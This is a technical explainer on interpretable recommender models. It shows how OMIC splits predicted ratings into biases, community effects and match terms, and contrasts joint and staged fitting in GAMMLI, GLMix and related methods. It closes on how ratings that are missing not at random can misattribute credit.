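Overlapping communities are hard to represent with orthonormal columns. If a film is both a comedy and a romance, the columns for those two genres are not orthogonal. An engineer can replace them with orthogonal columns that express the same patterns without changing the genres' joint contribution. But the new columns no longer each represent one genre, so dividing the contribution between comedy and romance requires a further convention.

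### Why BOMIC's split is double-centring

BOMIC's components are simple averages of the fitted table F, which has m users and n items. Every entry of the matrix X(1)X(1)ᵀ is 1/√m × 1/√m = 1/m, so multiplying a column of F by it replaces each user's value with the average over all users. X(1) and X(2) together contain a complete set of orthonormal patterns, so multiplying the column by X(1)X(1)ᵀ + X(2)X(2)ᵀ leaves it unchanged. Multiplying by X(2)X(2)ᵀ therefore subtracts the average. The item matrices do the same along the rows of F.

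Block (k,l) contributes X(k)X(k)ᵀ F Y(l)Y(l)ᵀ to the prediction. Working this out for user u and item i gives

- block (1,1): the average of the whole table
- block (2,1): u's row average − the average of the whole table
- block (1,2): i's column average − the average of the whole table
- block (2,2): F(u,i) − u's row average − i's column average + the average of the whole table

Statisticians call the last operation double-centring, because every row and every column of the result averages to zero. These are the conditions of the functional ANOVA with equal weight on every cell, and only one way of splitting the table meets them. BOMIC's components are therefore the functional ANOVA of its fitted table under those weights.

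BOMIC gives every cell equal weight, including the empty ones. In the Netflix data, the average user rated about 1.2 per cent of the films, so BOMIC's bias for such a user would be an average in which nearly 99 per cent of the terms are the model's predictions for films the user never rated. The bias is only as accurate as those predictions, and it can differ a lot from the average of the ratings the user actually gave.

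### Fill in, project, shrink, repeat

The fitting algorithm starts from any table of predictions, for example all zeros, and repeats four steps:

1. Put the actual ratings in the known cells and the current predictions in the empty ones.
2. Project the filled table onto each block, which means computing X(k)ᵀ F Y(l). In BOMIC this amounts to taking averages and subtracting them.
3. Find the singular values of each block, subtract that block's λ from each of them, and replace any negative result with zero.
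4. Add the blocks up again to get the new predictions.

The problem is hard to solve with missing cells, and filling the table makes it easy. Because the patterns are orthonormal, the squared error over a full table is the sum of the squared errors of the blocks, so the algorithm can solve each block separately. Subtracting λ from the singular values gives the exact solution for one block. With a single block that covers everything, the procedure is SoftImpute, a standard matrix completion method and the natural baseline for OMIC. SoftImpute can also represent biases, since a table of user and item biases has rank at most two. But it has only one penalty, so it cannot penalize the biases less without also penalizing the match less.

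The complete four-by-four table shows what the third step does. When a block contains a single pattern, its singular value is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The sixteen global biases of 3 give a singular value of 12. The user biases, item biases and community effects are each 0.5 or −0.5 in all sixteen cells, so each of these blocks has a singular value of 2. Only four cells have match terms, so the match block has a singular value of 1. Applying a penalty of λ = 0.4 to only the community and match blocks reduces their singular values from 2 and 1 to 1.6 and 0.6. For A and P, the community effect falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the match term from 0.5 to 0.3, and the prediction from 5 to 4.7. With λ = 1, the match term disappears. A zero in an explanation from OMIC can therefore mean that the penalty removed a weak pattern, and patterns confined to a few people are the most likely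 to be removed.

Under the standard penalty, A's bias fell to 0.4 because the latent factors absorbed the rest. OMIC can also shrink A's bias, but the match term cannot absorb the missing part, because that term must average to zero along A's row.

Ledent, Alves and Kloft prove that after i passes the objective exceeds its minimum by at most a constant divided by i + 1, so halving the guaranteed gap takes about twice as many passes. This guarantee does not directly bound how far any one component is from its final value. The method needs only modest memory for such large tables because a program never has to write out the filled table in full. It can store the table as the current predictions, which have low rank, plus corrections in the known cells.

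### What joint fitting changes

Suppose A's rating of P is missing. Fitting the biases first, by least squares on the fifteen known ratings, gives a prediction of 3.22 for the empty cell. SoftImpute with a very small penalty then completes the table of residuals. It puts 0.06 in the empty cell, so the final prediction is 3.28.

BOMIC with no penalty on the biases and a very small one on the match term predicts 3.4, the sum of 2.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Its match terms are products of a single factor, with the values 1, 3, −2 and −2 for users A to D and 0.1, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.2 for films P to S. For instance, B's predicted rating of P is 2.9 − 0.4 + 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 = 3, as in the table. The stepwise method uses the biases that leave the smallest squared residuals, but no single factor can reproduce those residuals. BOMIC's biases are slightly different because they allow a simpler match term. A joint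 fit lets evidence about taste correct the estimate of generosity, which a stepwise fit fixes before it estimates taste.

Neither method comes near the true rating of 5, because the missing rating is the one that showed A's liking for P. Without it, A's user bias also falls from +0.5 to +0.2. Knowing the communities does not help here. BOMIC+, with equal small penalties on its four interaction blocks and none on the others, predicts 3 because the three known ratings that community 1 gave to genre 1 are all 3.

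Joint fitting requires setting many penalties. BOMIC+ has nine, and trying every combination of five values for each would take almost two million training runs, so an engineer has to tie some of them together or fix them in advance. These choices affect what each component learns, because when the known ratings can be explained either generally through biases or specifically through the match, training favors the explanation with the lower penalty.

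### A unique split of a table that may not be unique

Ledent, Alves and Kloft prove that any given table splits into OMIC's blocks in only one way. The ratings may still not determine the components, because the fitted table may not be unique. The objective is convex, so it has no poor local minima, but it lacks the strong convexity that would guarantee a single best table. The squared error doesn't depend on the empty cells, and many ways of filling them can have the same nuclear norm.

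In a table with two users and two films, user 1 gives film 1 four stars, user 2 gives film 2 two stars, and the other two cells are empty. Suppose BOMIC has no penalty on the global bias, λ = 0.1 on the user biases and on the item biases, and some penalty on the match term. The global bias is then 3 and the match term is zero. The difference between the two ratings could mean that user 1 is more generous or that film 1 is better. The fit determines only that user 1's bias and film 1's bias add up to 0.9.

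| | All credit to the users | All credit to the films | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| User bias of user 1 | +0.9 | 0 | +0.45 |
| Item bias of film 1 | 0 | +0.9 | +0.45 |
| User 1 for film 1 (actual rating 4) | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| User 2 for film 2 (actual rating 2) | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| User 1 for film 2 (no rating) | 3.9 | 2.1 | 3 |
| User 2 for film 1 (no rating) | 2.1 | 3.9 | 3 |

All three columns reach the same minimum. Each is a different table with its own unique split, and the three tables have completely different values for the missing ratings. If the algorithm starts from a table of zeros, it ends in the last column by symmetry. If it starts at either of the other two solutions, it stays there. Penalizing user biases slightly more than item biases would shift all the credit to the films.

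In general, all the best tables agree on the known cells, because the squared error is strictly convex in those predictions. They can differ only in the empty cells, which are the ones a recommender has to fill. The example is extreme because the two users have no film in common. Real tables have many more connections between users, but a new user with two or three ratings is in a fairly similar position. An engineer could refit from several starting tables to see which users' biases the data don't determine.

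### What good side information buys

Ledent, Alves and Kloft also derive limits on how many ratings OMIC needs. According to the preprint, *Orthogonal Inductive Matrix Completion*, recovering the true table to within an error of ε takes at most on the order of

(n + m + (√n + √m) × √(mnr) × C) / ε²

ratings, where r is the rank of the table after the removal of the biases and C is its largest remaining entry. The n + m at the start is the price of the biases, roughly one rating for each user and each item. The rest is the price of the match term. For 10,000 users and 10,000 items, the first part is 20,000 and the second is 2 million × √r × C. Such bounds leave out constant factors, so the figures do not tell anyone how many ratings to collect, but they show which part is expensive. If the biases explain most of the variation, C is small and the requirement falls accordingly.

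Communities and other side information work in the same way. The more of the true table the chosen patterns explain, the less remains for the block that has to learn every user and item individually. For models that use side information alone, the later paper *Fine-grained Generalisation Analysis of Inductive Matrix Completion*, by Ledent, Alves and colleagues, lowered the best known requirement from about rd² ratings to about d^(3/2) × √r × log d, where d is the number of features describing each user and each item. This result assumes nothing about which cells users fill. Without side information, the requirement is about n^(3/2) × √r, up to logarithmic factors. Replacing 10,000 users with 100 features reduces the factor n^(3/2), a million, to d^(3/2), a thousand.

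That saving depends on the features fully describing people's tastes. Ledent, Soo and Nong (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Semi-supervised Matrix Completion with Distributional Side Information*, call this assumption a weakness of existing inductive methods, because in practice practitioners have to estimate the side information from other data. OMIC relies on it less because its patterns are complete, so the individual blocks can still capture whatever the communities miss, though this takes more ratings.

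The guarantees cover the average error on ratings that arrive the same way as the training ratings. If people seldom rate horror films, a model can meet the guarantee and still predict ratings for those films badly. BOMIC's user bias nevertheless gives every horror film full weight. A bound on prediction error therefore doesn't limit the error in the components unless users fill the table fairly evenly.

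### Tests on generated and real ratings

Ledent, Alves and Kloft tested OMIC on generated tables, where the true components are known, and varied how much the user biases mattered. *Orthogonal Inductive Matrix Completion* reports that OMIC adapted to these variations better than other methods and could recover the true table. Because the split into components is unique, a method that recovers the table also recovers the components. These tests are therefore the best evidence that OMIC's components can be accurate, though only for data with the structure the model assumes.

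The paper also compares methods on real datasets with relevant side information and concludes that OMIC surpasses the state of the art there.

The comparison with SoftImpute doesn't show how much of that advantage comes from learning the components together, because BOMIC+ also has separate biases, knows the communities and uses a different penalty for each block. Comparing BOMIC+ with a method that fits the biases first and then applies SoftImpute to the residuals would isolate the effect of joint fitting. Much of any gain over SoftImpute could come from the biases alone, which improved predictions on the Netflix data more than most refinements did. When Paterek compared stepwise and joint training on that data, joint training was only about 0.6 per cent better, and even that comparison did not fully isolate the effect of joint training. The clearest argument for joint fitting is still that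 it lets evidence about taste correct the biases.

The choice of baseline also calls for some caution, since Rendle and colleagues made an old method competitive again just by tuning it carefully. None of this counts against the paper's more modest claim that OMIC, which has to keep its components orthogonal, can still compete with the best earlier methods on real ratings.

### Reading the components

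Two illustrations show how a user or an engineer could use the result. The first breaks a single prediction for Goodreads, a site where readers rate books, into its components. The second shows the affinities between communities of users and communities of films in MovieLens.

The affinities come from block (2,2), which is the easiest part of the model to read after the biases. With ten user communities and eighteen genres, it has 180 entries, so an engineer can print it on a page and compare it with what is known about the audience. The match term is harder to read because it has as many entries as the whole ratings table.

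The affinities are relative. For each genre they must average to zero over all users, so a positive value for one community requires a negative value for another. Suppose a quarter of the users form a community that rates westerns 0.6 stars above what the biases predict, and everyone else belongs to a second community. The second community's affinity for westerns must then be −0.2. Its members may still rate westerns well above average, in which case the genre's general appeal, block (1,2), accounts for the high ratings. An engineer who wants to know how much a community likes a genre has to add several blocks together.

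The numbers in OMIC's breakdown of a prediction add up to the model's output, and no other split of the same fitted table meets the conditions. Explaining a black box's predictions afterwards requires choosing a method for dividing them, whereas OMIC already provides the division. The abstract lists "greater interpretability" as an added benefit, but this is a property of the equations. The paper offers the Goodreads breakdown as an illustration and reports no test with users in the main text or appendices, so it remains open whether readers understand "+0.3 from your community", find it convincing or choose better books because of it.

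### Learned communities and an unsplit total

OMIC takes its communities as given, but a service may know little about its users beyond what they watch. Ledent, Soo and Nong show how patterns could be learned from that viewing record. They separate explicit feedback, such as star ratings, from implicit feedback, the much larger record of what people watched, bought or clicked. They assume that the same hidden patterns shape both what people choose and how they rate it. They illustrate this with a table in which users and items fall into unknown groups, and both the chance of a rating and its value depend only on the user's group and the item's group.

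Ledent, Soo and Nong's method first finds patterns in the implicit data, then fits the ratings with those patterns as side information. One part of the error is proportional to √(nd/M), where n is the size of the table, d is the number of patterns and M is the number of interactions in the implicit data. The other part is proportional to √(dr/N), where N is the number of ratings. The table's size therefore affects only the part that shrinks with implicit data, which is easy to collect. If some cells are much more likely to receive a rating than others, the proof still needs at least about one rating for each user and item. When they removed most of the ratings from MovieLens and from Douban, a Chinese review site, their method could beat baselines that used only the remaining ratings. The patterns would improve the predictions of an OMIC-like model, but they have no names, so an engineer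 would have to work out what each community stands for before showing it to anyone.

Agarwal and colleagues also use a model with four parts, but they aim to estimate the total rather than each part. One part is explained by the features of both rows and columns, one by row features only, one by column features only, and one by neither. Features can have curved effects, so liking for a genre might rise with age and then fall. They write that OMIC imposes orthogonality to obtain unique and interpretable components, while they can estimate the total "without imposing orthogonality or separately identifying its four components".

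The derivation by Agarwal and colleagues shows how the sum of two estimates can be right even when each estimate is wrong. This can happen when hidden tastes are related to known features. Suppose older listeners like jazz more, but only because more of them play an instrument, which the data do not record. The estimate for the features then includes the age-related part of a hidden taste, and the estimate for the hidden tastes lacks exactly that part, so the two errors cancel when the estimates are added. An accurate sum is enough for forecasting sales, such as the tobacco sales on which Agarwal and colleagues test their method.

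OMIC makes the result unique by assigning whatever a community's members share to the community, but it still mixes causes. For a 60-year-old jazz lover who plays the saxophone, it would attribute part of the liking for jazz to the age group, and the prediction would be just as good as if the model had included data on who plays the saxophone.

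## What changes when the parts are functions of user and item features?

OMIC learns components for individual users, items and communities chosen in advance. A user bias of +0.5 means that the user rates generously, but it doesn't explain why, and the model can't learn a bias for someone who has rated nothing. If a service knows its users' ages and its films' genres, an engineer can make the components functions of those features instead. The age component then has the same value for everyone of the same age, and the engineer can plot it as a curve.

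The usual framework for this is the generalized additive model (GAM):

g(expected outcome) = constant + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + …

Each x is a feature and each h is a curve learned from the data. The link function g sets the scale on which the components add up. For star ratings it can leave the outcome unchanged. For yes-or-no outcomes it is usually the logarithm of the odds, so a component of +1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

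A sum of single-feature curves is not enough for a recommender. Like user biases, the curves for user features can't change the order of a user's recommendations, so every user would get the same ranking of items. Guo, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Recommendation Systems by Generalized Additive Models with Manifest and Latent Interactions*, therefore add two kinds of interaction. Their model, GAMMLI, has the form

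g(expected rating) = constant + main effects of user features + main effects of item features + manifest interactions + latent interaction

A manifest interaction depends on one observed user feature and one observed item feature, such as age and genre. The latent interaction is a product of latent factors, as in matrix factorisation, and captures what the observed features don't explain. Each main effect is a small neural network with one input, and each manifest interaction is a network with two, so an engineer can plot the main effects as lines and the manifest interactions as heatmaps. GAMMLI leaves out interactions between two user features, which could not change the order of items for any one user.

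### Where a user's generosity goes

GAMMLI has no separate bias for each user or item. Suppose the only features in the four-by-four table are the users' community and the films' genre. GAMMLI could then split A's rating of 5 for P as follows.

| GAMMLI component | Value for A and P | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3 | Global bias |
| Main effects of community and genre | 0 | Nothing, because the communities are equally generous and the genres equally popular |
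| Manifest interaction of community and genre | +0.5 | Community effect |
| Latent interaction | +1.5 | A's user bias, P's item bias and the match term, +0.5 each |

The name "latent interaction" is misleading here, since one star of the 1.5 does not come from the combination of A and P. The biases also take up two of the three factors in Guo and colleagues' latent interaction, leaving one for individual taste, which is just enough for the small table but probably not for thousands of real users. Features that predict generosity would help by moving part of it into the main effects.

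### Training in stages

GAMMLI's training has four steps:

1. Train all the main effects together, with the interactions set to zero. Shift each one so that its average is zero, then keep only the strongest, choosing how many by the error on held-out validation data.
2. Train the manifest interactions on the residuals. Centre and prune them in the same way, then fine-tune the remaining main effects and manifest interactions together.
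3. Sort users into clusters by their features, and do the same for items.
4. Fit the latent interaction to the residuals that remain.

The last step looks for user factors u and item factors v that minimise

sum over known ratings of (residual − u·v)² + λ × (sum of |u − average u of the cluster|² + sum of |v − average v of the cluster|²)

This penalty pulls factors towards the average of similar users or items, rather than towards zero as the standard penalty does. The algorithm solves for the item factors with the user factors held fixed, then does the reverse, and updates the cluster averages as it goes. For yes-or-no outcomes, it replaces the residual with a quantity that is large when the earlier stages gave the wrong outcome a high probability and close to zero when they gave the right outcome a high probability.

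The penalty also explains how GAMMLI handles new users. When a user has no ratings, only the penalty's pull toward the cluster average affects their factors, so the best factors are that average. GAMMLI assigns a newcomer to the cluster with the nearest features and uses that cluster's average factors. If the clusters in the small table are the two communities, the latent values of A and B for P are 1.5 and −0.5, which average 0.5. A newcomer to community 1 would get 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4 for P, halfway between A's 5 and B's 3.

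Centring is weaker than the functional ANOVA conditions because it makes an age-genre interaction average zero overall, but not for each age and each genre. Part of a main effect can therefore stay in the interaction unless an engineer purifies the model. Guo and colleagues mention a "marginal clarity constraint" that removes main effects from the manifest interactions, but the training steps they list enforce only the zero average. No comparable constraint applies to the latent interaction, so it can absorb the biases.

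### Why earlier stages get the shared credit

Fine-tuning lets the main effects and manifest interactions adjust to each other, but both are fixed before the latent stage begins. The model therefore attributes anything the features can predict to the features, even if a hidden pattern explains it better.

When the ratings can't separate the two, this is a convention, much like the functional ANOVA's preference for simple terms. In other cases the ratings could separate them, but staged fitting does not use the evidence. Suppose everyone gives good films 4 stars and weak films 3, and no recorded feature distinguishes the two. Younger and older users supply equally many ratings, but 80 per cent of the younger users' ratings are for good films, against 20 per cent of the older users'. Younger users then average 3.8 and older users 3.2, so the first stage learns an age effect of +0.3 for the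 young and −0.3 for the old. It leaves these residuals:

| | Good films | Weak films |
|---|---|---|
| Younger users | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Older users | +0.8 | −0.2 |

If the latent interaction reproduces the residuals, every prediction is right. But the explanation contains an age effect that doesn't exist, and a latent interaction that cancels it by making older users seem especially fond of good films. A joint fit with a bias for each film and only light penalties would show almost no age effect, because younger and older users rate the same films alike.

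Engineers can also get closer to the joint fit by repeating the stages, a procedure called backfitting. If the second stage learns one bias per film, the first pass gives biases of +0.32 and −0.32. Refitting the first stage then lowers the age effect from 0.3 to 0.11, and another round lowers it to 0.04. *neuralGAM* (2025), a software package that learns one neural network per feature, uses backfitting.

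Staging has a practical advantage for new users because it trains the feature components to predict as well as they can on their own. When someone has no rating history, the prediction comes mostly from those components. In a jointly trained model, factors that a new user doesn't have may account for some of what the feature components could have predicted.

### How well GAMMLI predicts

Guo and colleagues tested GAMMLI on three real datasets. MovieLens 1M has a million ratings from 6,040 users, with gender, age, occupation and genre as features. The Santander dataset shows which of 22 bank products customers bought. The admissions dataset has the profiles of more than 14,000 students and their results at 54 American universities, so the model trained on it predicts the universities' decisions rather than the students' tastes.

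For the two yes-or-no datasets, the measure is the AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The comparison includes XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, and a plain matrix factorisation labelled SVD. It also includes a factorisation machine, which extends matrix factorisation to arbitrary features, and DeepFM, which combines a factorisation machine with a deep neural network.

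| Model | MovieLens 1M, RMSE (lower is better) | Santander, AUC (higher is better) | Admissions, AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMMLI | 0.9187 | 0.9954 | 0.7486 |
| Factorisation machine | 0.8584 | 0.9901 | 0.7046 |
| DeepFM | 0.8578 | 0.9899 | 0.7207 |
| XGBoost | 1.0622 | 0.9947 | 0.7780 |
| SVD | 1.1373 | 0.9867 | 0.5110 |

On MovieLens, GAMMLI's error is 7 per cent higher than the factorisation machine's. Additivity doesn't explain this gap, since a factorisation machine is also a sum of a constant, a weight for each feature and a product of latent factors for each pair of features. Engineers normally include user and item identities among the features, and the weights for those identities are user and item biases. GAMMLI has no such biases, and the features it uses instead are weak. Predicting the average rating for everyone gives an RMSE of about 1.12 on this dataset,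 and XGBoost only reduced that to 1.0622.

The SVD result of 1.1373 is worse than the result of predicting the average, which a working matrix factorisation should easily beat. Guo and colleagues searched systematically for GAMMLI's best cluster numbers and penalty but left most settings of the other models at their defaults. Rendle and colleagues improved an old baseline a lot by tuning it, so GAMMLI's wins are less certain than its losses.

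GAMMLI's lead over XGBoost on Santander is tiny, and the test may favor GAMMLI. The bank's records contain purchases but no refusals, so Guo and colleagues estimated the missing entries with SoftImpute and used a threshold to pick reliable negative examples. The negatives are therefore cases where a low-rank model had already predicted that a purchase was unlikely, and even SVD, another low-rank model, scored 0.9867.

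GAMMLI also had the lowest error on simulated ratings, 0.5405 against 0.6149 for DeepFM, but the simulation used GAMMLI's own formula. Guo and colleagues say the noise they added had a standard deviation of one. That would make an RMSE below 1 impossible on noisy test ratings, so these errors must be on some other scale.

They write that GAMMLI wins "by a great margin" for users and items absent from the training data, and it did so against the factorisation methods. On the admissions data, its AUC was 0.7301, against 0.6654 for DeepFM and 0.7169 for XGBoost. But on the simulated data, GAMMLI and XGBoost practically tied, with errors of 1.5130 and 1.5200, and GAMMLI's error varied by about 0.4 between runs.

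### The largest component is the hardest to read

To compare components across a whole dataset, Guo and colleagues define an importance ratio:

importance ratio = average squared value of the component / sum of the average squared values of all components

The averages are taken over the training data. For the latent interaction, the calculation first subtracts its mean. The ratios add up to 100 per cent of the variation in the model's components, not of the variation in the actual outcomes.

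| Component of the admissions model | Importance ratio |
|---|---|
| Latent interaction | 41.48% |
| University's ranking | 26.4% |
| GRE verbal score with ranking | 9.5% |
| Grade average | 9.2% |
| Public or private university | 6.1% |
| Major with ranking | 3.8% |
| Major | 3.4% |

The components based on features are easy to interpret. They show that highly ranked universities reject most applicants, that better grades always help, and that students with a GRE verbal score above about 155 have a better chance at the top 50 universities. The latent interaction yields only a heatmap of eleven groups of students and three groups of universities, which shows how well the groups match but not why. Guo and colleagues looked for an explanation in the groups' profiles and found that two groups with similar results differed mainly in their undergraduate colleges, a feature with little importance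 elsewhere in the model.

The 41.48 per cent probably overstates the role of individual matches. In the small table, the latent interaction has an importance ratio of 69 per cent, but only 8 points of that come from the match terms and the rest comes from the user and item biases. In the admissions model, the latent interaction may also include a student's general strength, such as good references, and a university's selectivity beyond its ranking.

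Some of the latent interaction's 41.48 per cent may also be chance, because the ratio comes from the training data and so includes any accidental patterns the latent factors picked up. SVD, which uses no features, barely beat guessing on the admissions test. Comparing GAMMLI's test scores with and without the latent interaction would show how much of that share helps to predict new decisions. For the simulated data, Guo and colleagues plot the loss as each stage is added, and it drops substantially at the latent stage.

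Learning the parts in stages also affects the importance ratio. In the example of good and weak films, age would get a ratio of 36 per cent even though it has no effect on anyone's ratings.

### A shared model plus one for each group

GAMMLI uses clusters only to guide its latent factors. Christakopoulou and Karypis (2018), in *Local Latent Space Models for Top-N Recommendation*, go further and give each group of users a latent model of its own, which they add to a model shared by everyone. They reason that all diners care whether a restaurant is clean, for example, but only some care about vegan options. The data are ones and zeros, for items that a user did or did not buy or rate, and the predicted score is

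score = w × shared model's score + (1 − w) × group model's score

where each user has a personal weight w between 0 and 1. Training starts with groups of users who behave similarly and a weight of 0.5 for everyone. It fits the shared model and the group models, finds the weight that minimises each user's squared error, and repeats. One version keeps the groups fixed but lets their models have different ranks. Another uses the same rank for every group but moves users to whichever group fits them best. Christakopoulou and Karypis didn't combine the two because most users would then drift to the group with the highest rank, and the model would overfit.

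To test the models, they hid one item per user and checked whether it appeared among the top ten recommendations. On data from a grocery shop, the shared model alone succeeded 13.4 per cent of the time, group models alone 27.1 per cent, and both together 28.3 per cent. On MovieLens 10M, the figures were 29.5, 31.1 and 32 per cent. Groups therefore helped far more with groceries than with films, and adding the shared model to them brought a small gain on both. An earlier method of theirs, GLSLIM, which combines shared and group-specific similarities between items, was more accurate on all five datasets. But on MovieLens 10M, GLSLIM took 199 minutes to train, or 54 when it started from a previous model, compared with 9 for the newer method.

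The two parts do not separate common tastes from group tastes. Both models learn from the same purchases, scaled by w and 1 − w, and neither fits the other's residuals. If both would give milk a score of 0.8, a customer with a weight of 0.5 gets 0.4 from each, and one with a weight of 0.9 gets 0.72 and 0.08, for the same total. A large group component therefore doesn't mean that the group's taste is unusual, whereas OMIC's community effect contains only what distinguishes a community.

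### Personal coefficients on named features

LinkedIn, the professional network, found a way to make the personal part of a prediction refer to named features. Its model GLMix, short for generalized linear mixed model, comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *GLMix*. In the form that Ma, Chen and Agarwal (2017), in *How LinkedIn Makes Personalized Recommendations via Photon-ML Machine Learning tool*, describe for job recommendations, the log-odds that a member applies for a job are the sum of three terms:

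- a global term, with the same coefficients for everyone, which uses features of the member, the job and the context, and combinations of these
- a per-member term, in which the member's own coefficients multiply the job's features
- a per-job term, in which the job's own coefficients multiply the member's features

If a member keeps applying for remote jobs, that member's coefficient for "remote" rises. An engineer can interpret this coefficient directly, unlike a latent factor. Each coefficient is a deviation from general behaviour, and training pulls it towards zero when there is little data. New members therefore get the global model's prediction, while GAMMLI would give them the average of their cluster. Individual coefficients still need careful interpretation when two job features nearly always occur together, such as two programming skills, because the pull towards zero splits the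 effect between their coefficients.

These models can be very large; Ma and colleagues mention tens of billions of parameters. Their training method updates the global, per-member and per-job terms in turn until the values settle, so later terms can correct earlier ones, as in backfitting. For LinkedIn's job search, by contrast, Saha and Arya (2017), in *Generalized Mixed Effect Models for Personalizing Job Search*, used staged fitting. In their experiments they kept the existing ranking model fixed and trained new coefficients for each search query on top of it, so whatever the old model already explained is still attributed to it. The new coefficients raised the AUC from 0.64 to 0.70, and in a live test the model increased clicks on "apply" by 5.8 per cent over the old one. Saha and Arya left out per-member and per-job terms because millions of extra coefficient sets would have made the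 search too slow.

Zhang and colleagues report that GLMix generated 20 to 40 per cent more job applications when LinkedIn deployed it in its job recommender. Later versions became more accurate by including features that are harder to interpret. LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters already used boosted trees, and Ozcaglar, Geyik and colleagues (2019), in *Entity Personalized Talent Search Models with Tree Interaction Features*, fed the trees' score into GLMix as a feature. With the score alone, adding terms for individual recruiters and their contracts reduced the gain in top-result precision over the trees from 7.4 to 5.4 per cent. When they also included the rules that the trees had learned, the personal terms raised the gain from 4.8 to 8.5 per cent. Personalisation therefore improved top-result precision only when the coefficients could apply to combinations of features, and a coefficient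 on such a combination is much harder to explain than one on a single feature such as "remote".

*Generalized Deep Mixed Models* (2022) replaces the global term with a deep neural network and keeps the per-member and per-job terms. The prediction is still a sum, and one can still see how far a member departs from the general pattern, but that pattern is now a black box. Other researchers have built individual effects into the network itself, which often makes population trends harder to distinguish from individual deviations, according to *Integrating Neural Encoders in Bayesian Generalized Linear Mixed Models for Multimodal Data* (2026). LinkedIn has since developed a shared model for its feed, jobs and search. In *360Brew*, Firooz and Sanjabi (2025) describe it as a large language model that reads profiles and past interactions as text.

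### The accuracy gap in 2025 and 2026

The accuracy lost by using a feature-based sum depends on how informative the features are and on whether the model may also learn about individuals. GAMMLI's 7 per cent gap on MovieLens comes from a setting where individual histories are long and the features are poor.

The gap can vanish when users have no history in the catalogue. Dai and El-Roby (2026), in *EviSnap*, predict how Amazon customers will rate books, films or music from their reviews in one of the other categories. A language model first extracts short phrases such as "live energy" from reviews, together with the sentences that support them, and the system groups similar phrases into concepts. The predicted rating is then

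average rating + item bias + sum over concepts of (match term + user term + item term)

The match term multiplies the user's liking for a concept by its presence in the item. Adding the three terms for each concept avoids one ambiguity, because credit that moves between a concept's match term and its user term stays within the same total. The sum equals the prediction exactly, except when EviSnap trims the prediction to the one-to-five range. Without tuning, EviSnap had the lowest error in five of six transfers between categories and the second lowest in the other, compared with five standard models.

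The evidence from tabular data outside recommendation is broader. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested an additive model with two-feature interactions on 300 datasets, where it ranked in the top third of about 30 models. On 40 of the datasets, they also withheld whole regions of the data from training, and the additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a leading tree method.

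Leaving out interactions can make predictions much less accurate. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) reports an RMSE of 100.2 for a plain GAM on bicycle hire, against 39.4 for XGBoost, but no gap on Adult, a standard dataset about incomes. Bicycle hire has rush hours only on working days, which separate curves for the hour and the day can't represent. Letting each curve change with up to three conditions on other features closed 71 per cent of the bicycle hire gap.

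Interactions are especially hard to model in recommenders, which often have so many features. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) explains that the simplest way to add interactions to neural additive models needs a separate function for every pair of features, so its method selects features first. Saha and Arya had about 10,000 job features. Pairing them with 100 member features the way GAMMLI does would require about a million small networks.

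Many commercial recommenders avoid the problem by training a simple interaction model alongside a deep network and combining the two, for instance by adding their outputs. According to *tensorFM* (2026), a series of studies has found such combinations more accurate. But the deep network can learn anything that the simple model can, so its share of the sum has no fixed meaning. *The Vocabulary Is Already Here* (2026) instead divides the difference between two items' scores exactly into contributions from features with readable descriptions. A neural network still computes much of each contribution, so the reader learns which features favoured an item but not how the network arrived at their values.

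## Can unevenly collected data give the credit to the wrong part?

In the four-by-four table, A's ratings average 3.5, half a star above the global bias of 3. Suppose A had rated only P and Q, the films in the genre that A's community prefers. Those ratings average 4.0, so a simple calculation gives A a user bias of +1.0 instead of +0.5. Correcting for the films' appeal doesn't help, because P's item bias of +0.5 and Q's of −0.5 cancel out. The extra half star is the community effect, which is counted as part of A's user bias because A rated only films in that genre.

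If everyone chooses films this way, the error ends up in a different component. Suppose A and B rate only P and Q, and C and D rate only R and S. The eight ratings average 3.5, so the global bias is half a star too high, while A's user bias is back at the correct +0.5. R's two ratings average 4, so its item bias is +0.5. The prediction for A and R is then 3.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4.5, a full star above the rating in the complete table. Testing the model on more ratings of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, because nobody rates films in the other genre. BOMIC doesn't prevent such errors, since it fills the empty cells using the same selective ratings.

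### Ratings that are missing for a reason

Fitting a model to the known ratings alone is safe if the other ratings are "missing at random", meaning that the chance that a rating is missing can depend on the known ratings but not on the values of the missing ones. This condition fails when a user skips a horror film because they expect to hate it.

Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, tested the condition on Yahoo's internet radio service, LaunchCast. In 2006 they had 5,400 listeners rate ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000, then compared these ratings with those the same people had given to songs they had chosen to rate. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs. About 65 per cent of the listeners said their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. When asked how often they rate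 songs, 94 per cent answered "very often" for songs they love, 78 per cent for songs they hate and 37 per cent for songs they feel neutral about.

Listeners could also influence which songs LaunchCast played, so they probably heard more music they liked before deciding what to rate. A harsher mood during the survey is unlikely to explain the low ratings, because in about 1,700 cases a listener had rated the same song both by choice and in the survey, and the two ratings agreed well.

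Selective ratings also distort the tests used to compare models. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) simulates users who seldom rate films they dislike. It compares two sets of predictions, one that mistakes some one-star films for five-star films and one that mistakes some four-star films for five-star films. Their average errors over all ratings, observed or not, were 0.102 and 0.026. Over the observed ratings alone, the errors were 0.011 and 0.173, which makes the worse predictions look better.

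Their remedy is to divide each squared error by the rating's propensity, the probability that the rating would be observed:

sum over known ratings of (rating − prediction)² / propensity + penalty

Suppose A rates films in the preferred genre with probability 0.8 and other films with probability 0.2. If A has rated P, Q and R, the plain average is 3.83. Weighting each rating by the inverse of its propensity gives 3.67, which is closer to the true 3.5. But if A has rated only P and Q, both ratings get the same weight and the average is still 4.0. The method corrects errors on average over many ratings, provided every user-item pair has some chance of being rated, but it can't recover one person's generosity from ratings that person never gave.

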